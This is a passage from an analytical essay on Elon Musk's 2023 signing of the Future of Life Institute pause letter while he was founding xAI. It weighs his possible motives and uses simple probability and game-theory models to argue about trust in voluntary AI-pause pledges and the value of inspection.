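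One way to make sense of this is to compare AI's builders to parents, who cannot control their adult children but still influence them through their upbringing. If nobody will be able to control advanced AI, its builders can influence only the goals it starts with, and in 2023 Musk claimed to know how to give it the right ones. Landymore notes, however, that Musk did not argue to the Cursor staff that his company was the only one that could be trusted to build AI safely. Without that claim, building advanced AI first is good for SpaceX but has no obvious benefit for anyone else.

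The dates also complicate Musk's July account, in which he decided to build an AI because he could see that development was not going to slow down. X.AI Corp. already existed when the letter appeared, so he must have reached that conclusion before he signed, and not because of how the laboratories responded. This is consistent with his remark that signing was futile. But a sincere signatory in his position could easily have helped by announcing that he was starting a laboratory and would hold it to the same limit if the others agreed to theirs. The offer would have required almost nothing of him and would have made the letter more persuasive.

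#### Because he had not yet changed his mind

Musk may have opposed the race in March 2023 and changed his mind later, and he has said something like this himself. After xAI had installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus supercomputer, he wrote on X that he had "resisted AI for too long" and had been "Living in denial", as Outlook Business' *xAI CEO Musk Says He "Resisted AI Too Long"* reported. He added, "Now it is game on."

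This explanation fits the record worst. Musk was not resisting AI when he signed the letter, since he had already incorporated an AI company and, by most reports, was recruiting for it. He may have decided later to compete harder and spend more, but that would only have increased the scale of what he was already doing.

Musk did not settle on his new view either. On 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his essay on slowing down, Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Bates, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Days before, he had dismissed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who accused the company of gambling with people's lives, as part of a "psy op" (psychological operation). He then more or less agreed that AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction, according to Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*.

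Musk's support for Amodei doesn't show which of the earlier explanations is right, because a sincere believer in slowing down would support him, and so would the head of a company far behind the leaders. Musk had admitted in court that xAI was much smaller than OpenAI. His commercial interests are mixed, since Legum mentions that SpaceX both competes with Anthropic and sells it computing capacity.

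#### Because it cost him nothing

*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) treats Musk's three words in 2026 and his signature in 2023 as the same reflex, a statement that was easy to make and to ignore. Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy", and Grech accuses both Musk and Altman of going silent. That is a little unfair to Musk, who said on a podcast the same day as Trump's attack that the danger of AI was "very significant at this point", though that was also an easy statement to make.

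To put Grech's point more exactly, an action is evidence of a motive only if people with other motives would have been less likely to take it. Suppose a sincere person in Musk's position had a 90 percent chance of signing, and an opportunist had an 80 percent chance. An observer who thought the two equally likely should respond to the signature by raising the chance that Musk was sincere from 50 percent to 53 percent. Now suppose Musk had publicly delayed xAI for six months, which 40 percent of sincere people and 2 percent of opportunists might have done. Starting again from 50 percent, the observer should then be 95 percent sure that he was sincere. These numbers are invented, but a delay would realistically have been much stronger evidence than the signature.

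Musk's signature reveals very little about him, and his other actions somewhat more. Most likely, he was genuinely worried about AI, preferred to control the technology himself, and saw no reason not to sign a letter that might inconvenience OpenAI. His silence about X.AI Corp. counts against him more than founding the company does, since the race argument can excuse competing but not hiding it.

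### What his conduct means for the letter

None of this refutes the letter, because its argument does not rest on Musk's honesty. Simeon Campos, who runs the AI safety start-up SaferAI, told Perrigo on the day of the release that he had signed because nobody can manage the risks of a system whose inventors do not know how it works or what it can do. A reader can check that claim by looking at what companies know about their models. Musk's entry into the business does not make it less true. Marcus had already asked people to judge the letter by its content.

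Signatories' motives matter more where the letter relied on their reputations. Anyone alarmed in March 2023 because Elon Musk was alarmed had a reason to reconsider in April. They could still rely on Bengio and Russell, who knew far more about AI and had no new company to promote. FLI gained publicity from Musk's name, but later had to use some of it to answer questions about him.

His case exposes a weakness in FLI's proposal. The limit was set just above GPT-4, so companies that had not reached it could carry on as before. FLI wanted the pause to include "all key actors", but in March 2023 X.AI Corp. was two weeks old, had no model, and would not have been counted as one. Inspectors who looked only for training runs above the limit would have had no reason to visit it. To be fair to the leading companies, a pause would have needed a rule for newcomers, such as requiring them to declare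 their chip purchases.

People who thought a pause was hopeless can also point to Musk. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the proposal "not plausibly implementable" in June 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that year to warn about AI, said that if the research did not happen in America, it would happen in China. If even a signatory was preparing to compete, companies that had not signed could hardly be expected to hold back. This is a strong argument against relying on goodwill, but a weaker one against a government moratorium, which would have applied to Musk whatever his intentions.

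#### Trust in voluntary pledges

The damage to voluntary agreements is more serious, because they work only if each company believes the others will keep their word. If both chief executives in the two-company example from Tegmark's race argument preferred a joint pause to winning the market, pausing together might be worth 5 to each of them instead of 3. Each would still score 4 for continuing alone, 0 for pausing alone and 1 if both continued.

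Let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 5*p* on average, and continuing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Pausing is better only if *p* is more than one half. Both executives want the same thing, but they will still race if each thinks the other is more likely than not to cheat.

With more companies, a small loss of trust can change whether a company should pause. Suppose a company has four rivals, and the pause fails if any of them secretly continues. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four do is about 66 percent, and the company should pause. If each rival's chance drops to 80 percent, the chance that all four keep their word is about 41 percent, and the company should continue.

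Musk had made no pledge to break. But competitors who remember 2023 have learned that someone can publicly call for restraint while making unannounced preparations to compete, and they will probably trust the next such call a little less. Sincere executives will be trusted less too, since outsiders cannot tell who is sincere.

The usual remedy is inspection. In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories asked for ways to slow AI down. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance for confirming that a slowdown was actually happening and for holding every company to the same rules at the same time. With reliable checks, *p* depends much less on anyone's character and more on what inspectors find.

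The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan are a modest version of this. Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would let them in too, but Musk did not promise this in his three-word reply.
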